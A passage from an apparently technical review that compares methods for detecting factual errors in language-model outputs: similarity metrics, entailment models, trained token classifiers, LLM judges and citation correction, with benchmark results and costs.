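The HaluEval errors are synthetic, like the swapped answers, although Sinha calls them real. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) explains that ChatGPT was prompted to produce plausible but incorrect content for HaluEval, so these errors are difficult by design. The contrast between 0% and 100% is therefore between easy and hard synthetic errors. RAGTruth is better evidence on natural errors, because human annotators marked mistakes that models made when prompted for correct answers.

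In HaluEval's question-answering task, wrong answers tend to be more similar to the source than right ones. Faujdar and Kadvani compared lightweight detectors on HaluEval's three tasks, and for the similarity measures they counted high overlap with the source as a sign of error. BERTScore then reached an AUC of 0.821 on question answering. If low similarity had been the sign of error, as is usual, it would have scored 0.179, far below chance.

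Length may explain much of this. Some correct answers are only a name or a number, such as "two", while wrong ones can be whole sentences, such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". Faujdar and Kadvani used F-measures, which also reward covering more of the source. With a 60-word source, a correct one-word answer gets a ROUGE-L of 2/61, or about 0.03. A wrong six-word answer that shares four words with the source, in the same order, gets 8/66, or about 0.12. ROUGE-L reached 0.817 on this task, almost the same as BERTScore. Sinha's token score should be less sensitive to length, since it is a share of the answer's tokens.

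### What did the token score measure?

Sinha doesn't say which similarity function the 0.3 cut-off applies to. The revised paper drops the cut-off and describes the score as the percentage of content tokens with low lexical overlap.

If the function was the cosine of contextual embeddings, almost no token would fall below the 0.3 cut-off and count as poorly matched, because in BERTScore's recommended model even tokens from unrelated sentences have best matches of about 0.83 on average. If the function tested whether two words were the same, the cut-off would make no difference, and $T$ would be the share of new content words.

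Either way, many wrong answers would score exactly 0, as Output A would. If more than 5% of the known errors score 0, the only threshold that catches 95% of them is 0, which flags every answer. The revised paper reports a false-alarm rate of 100% for the token score, along with an AUC of 0.65. A high false-alarm rate at this target may therefore be due more to tied scores than to the embeddings. It is also weak evidence about BERTScore and ESTIME, which Sinha did not test.

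The study shows that these three scores, combined in the ways Sinha tried, can't support a 95% guarantee on HaluEval. A fundamental limit would mean that no use of embeddings could do better, and trained models that work on token vectors are strong evidence against that. Sinha also didn't compare a model before and after training on human feedback, so the idea that this training produces the undetectable errors remains a conjecture.

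### Matching sentences instead of tokens

The smallest change to token matching is to use longer units. Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024), in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, propose SBERTScore, which computes one vector $v$ per sentence with a model trained for that purpose. For a summary $Y$ and source $X$, its precision is

$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y}\max_{s\in X}\cos(v_t,v_s).$$

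Each summary sentence now has a single match, so "York" in Output A can't match one source sentence while "bridge" matches another.

Ye and colleagues tested SBERTScore and source-based BERTScore on summaries from nine news datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries that pass and the share of inconsistent ones that are flagged. Random guessing would give 0.5. SBERTScore reached 0.779 and source-based BERTScore 0.759. Matching single tokens with the SBERTScore model gave 0.767, so somewhat more than half of the small gain came from matching sentences. The summaries came from models such as BART and PEGASUS, which predate ChatGPT.

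A sentence vector can still miss a single word that changes the sentence's meaning. Ye and colleagues compared a sentence about liking rainy days with its negation, and with a sentence about listening to music on rainy days. SBERTScore was nearly the same for both pairs, although only the negation contradicts the original. Rizwan and colleagues similarly found in their lexicality study that shared words still influenced models trained to embed whole sentences.

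*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* uses SBERTScore to train summarizers. A model writes two similar summaries of the same text, and SBERTScore and the entailment metric SummaC each score both. The method discards pairs that the two metrics rank differently, which were 27% to 37% of the total, and uses the rest to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring summary. Comparing two near-identical summaries was also BERTScore's strongest task on *BUMP*.

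The results below are for pairs of the two most probable summaries on XSum. They are average scores from AlignScore, a separate trained checker.

| Model | Before | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both, disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B distilled) | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 83.0 |

SBERTScore alone helped the old summarizer a great deal but made both newer models slightly worse. Even with both metrics, the newer models gained little, perhaps because similarity works well when a model makes many gross errors but poorly when the remaining errors are subtle. But AlignScore is itself an automatic metric, and a human reader may not notice differences of a point or so.

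### Entailment models

An entailment model reads the source and the output together, so its judgement of "York" can depend on everything the source says about mayors and bridges. Faujdar and Kadvani compared one with the similarity measures on 2,000 HaluEval examples per task. These are the AUCs:

| Method | Answers | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
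| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| Entailment model | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Entailment and sentence similarity | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

The first three rows and the similarity part of the last row use high similarity as a sign of error. The combination's lead on answers may therefore depend on how HaluEval's errors were made, and it could disappear on data where errors make the output less similar to the source.

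The figures for summaries are poor because the source documents were truncated. Their median length was 3,458 characters, but BERTScore received only the first 512 and the entailment model only the first 800. When Faujdar and Kadvani split each document into chunks, scored each summary sentence against every chunk and kept the best result, the entailment model's AUC rose from 0.567 to 0.683. They didn't repeat this for BERTScore, so its AUC of 0.469 mainly reflects the truncation.

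In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) fine-tuned entailment models on data from a shared task on scientific question answering. The fine-tuned models did better than both a prompted language model and a system that combined embedding and entailment features.

### Trained token classifiers

A token classifier also processes both texts together, but it classifies every output token. The tagger in CTC was an early example. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a more recent one on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 answers, business reviews and news summaries in which people marked the errors. The program feeds the source, the question and the answer to ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, though Kovács and Recski used at most 4,096. A final layer uses each answer token's vector to compute the probability that the source doesn't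 support that token. The program flags neighboring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 as a single passage.

One error in RAGTruth closely resembles Output A. The source says that the third quartile "splits lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data, but a language model wrote that it splits the highest 75%. Both "highest" and "75%" are in the source, so a count of shared words misses the error, and BERTScore would probably deduct very little. ESTIME might catch it, because the source has "lowest" in the matching context. Modern models therefore make the kind of error ESTIME is suited to catch, but one example isn't enough to tell how often.

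The next table gives F1 scores for detecting whether a RAGTruth output contains any error.

| Detector | All tasks | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-HAT (trained language model, 8 billion parameters) | 83.9 | 67.6 |
| LettuceDetect, large (396 million) | 79.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 2, trained on RAGTruth (13 billion) | 78.7 | 59.1 |
| Luna (trained token classifier) | 65.4 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 63.4 | 47.6 |

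LettuceDetect beat a much larger prompted model, but it was trained on errors by the same language models that produced the test outputs. Every detector here did worse on summaries than on all tasks combined. LettuceDetect found 56% of the summaries with errors, and 36% of the summaries it flagged had no errors. It was worse at locating the exact passages with errors in summaries, where its F1 was 44.6.

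The comparison includes neither BERTScore nor ESTIME, but it is still evidence against a fundamental limit on what embeddings can detect, because LettuceDetect's final layer uses only embeddings. Unlike BERTScore, LettuceDetect computes its embeddings from the source and answer together, and training has adapted them to the task.

The main drawback of LettuceDetect's method is that it needs labeled errors for training. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extended the method to Icelandic and Danish by having a language model write wrong answers with the errors marked. A classifier trained on such data might recognize artificial errors better than natural ones. BERTScore and ESTIME avoid this problem because they don't need labeled errors.

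### Language-model judges

An LLM judge also needs no labeled errors, and it can in principle work out that inaugurating a bridge means opening it. On RAGTruth's summaries, GPT-4-turbo caught 97.6% of those with errors, but more than two thirds of the summaries it flagged had none. In Sinha's test, GPT-4o-mini raised few false alarms but missed a third of the errors. The two tests also used different prompts and data, so the difference in results isn't due only to the models. Still, the results show that a recommendation to use a judge is incomplete without measured rates of both missed errors and false alarms.

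Both judges are also well behind today's models, which probably do better, but smaller detectors have improved too. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) reports results comparable to those of large language models, and in some cases better, on several open datasets.

### Correcting citations

Token matching remains useful for finding which document supports a claim, rather than whether any does. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) studied a question-answering product at Amazon whose answers cite the retrieved documents. When one model cited a document that didn't support its claim, another retrieved document did about 80% of the time.

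Their program splits the answer into claims, compares each claim with every retrieved document, and replaces the citations with the best-matching documents. One version uses the formula for BERTScore precision. Another uses the same formula with a model they trained to score a claim higher against a document that supports it than against a similar one that lacks the fact. Human auditors checked the answers to 50 questions. The gains are relative to the uncorrected answers, and the times are 90th percentiles.

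| Matching method | Facts correctly cited | Overall accuracy | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared keywords | +12.0% | +12.7% | 0.014 |
| Keywords and relevance to the question | +13.6% | +15.5% | 0.015 |
| BERTScore, untrained | +3.2% | +2.6% | 0.389 |
| BERTScore, trained for the task | +13.7% | +15.8% | 0.389 |
| Language model | +7.0% | +1.9% | 1.586 |

Counting shared keywords worked much better than untrained BERTScore and was almost 30 times faster. It worked this well only because the answers reused many words from the right documents. Training the embeddings while keeping the same matching formula removed the gap, which again suggests that the weakness is in the vectors. With 50 questions, a gain of 2.6% is about one more correct answer, so the top two methods are effectively tied.

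The best method also depended on which model wrote the answers. For one newer model that already cited well, the keyword method cut the model's accuracy advantage over the baseline model from 21% to 10.5%, while trained BERTScore left that advantage unchanged.

None of these methods would detect an invented claim. The program always assigns a claim as many citations as it had before, even if no document supports it. Output B would get a citation to the article about the mayor of Leeds, which is the most relevant article but doesn't mention Derby.

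### Tracing an answer through the model's own vectors

When a language model writes an answer from a source, it computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token of both. *Peering into the mind of language models* (Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2024) uses these hidden states to locate the part of the source an answer came from. A 2025 paper by Phukan and colleagues uses contextual embeddings similarly, for models that process images as well as text. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), a training-free method for long documents, cites both papers.

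Matching hidden states probably works best on copied wording because, as with BERTScore, the vectors retain information about the token itself. Some related methods instead use attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that a small set of attention heads, the components that compute these weights, reliably point to the source of an answer while the model writes it. That study covers extractive questions, whose answers are passages of the source, so it can't show how well the method handles rewording. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also includes news summaries written by Llama 3.1.

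A toy experiment by Maheshwari and colleagues gives weak evidence that attention can follow a paraphrase. They gave a small model four one-sentence documents and asked, for instance, for a batsman who can bat with a "damaged" bat, where the document had "broken". Attention peaked near the right document for all four questions, but that is too few to prove much.

All these methods find the passage a model used, but that passage may not support what the model wrote. If a model read the example source and produced Output A, a perfect method would point to the sentence about the bridge. A reader who checked that sentence would see the error at once, but the method wouldn't have detected it.

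### What the methods cost

On a laptop without a graphics card, Faujdar and Kadvani scored about 900 outputs per second with ROUGE-L, 62 with BERTScore and 3.9 with the entailment model. Splitting long documents into chunks required about 20 times as many runs of the entailment model, so each summary took roughly five seconds. ESTIME would be slower than BERTScore with a model of the same size, because it runs the model eight times on each stretch of text.

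Sentence matching takes less computation than sentence-level entailment because the program processes each sentence once and reuses its vector. For a summary of 3 sentences and an article of 40, SBERTScore needs 43 model runs, one for each sentence, while an entailment model needs 120, one for each pair. Ye and colleagues measured a similar ratio between SBERTScore and SummaC, an entailment-based metric. SBERTScore was about three times as fast as SummaC and 30 times as fast as a question-answering metric. LettuceDetect, a trained classifier, checks 30 to 60 outputs per second on one graphics card, which is fast enough for most uses of BERTScore.

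The two versions of Sinha's paper give different prices for using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. In the revised version, it costs \$15 per 1,000 answers, 150 times as much as the combined embedding scores. The first version gives about \$0.02 for 200 answers, or \$0.10 per 1,000, which is the same as the revised version's figure for the embedding scores. If the lower figure is right, the judge's disadvantage is its speed, since it takes 1.8 seconds per answer and the embedding scores take 0.012.
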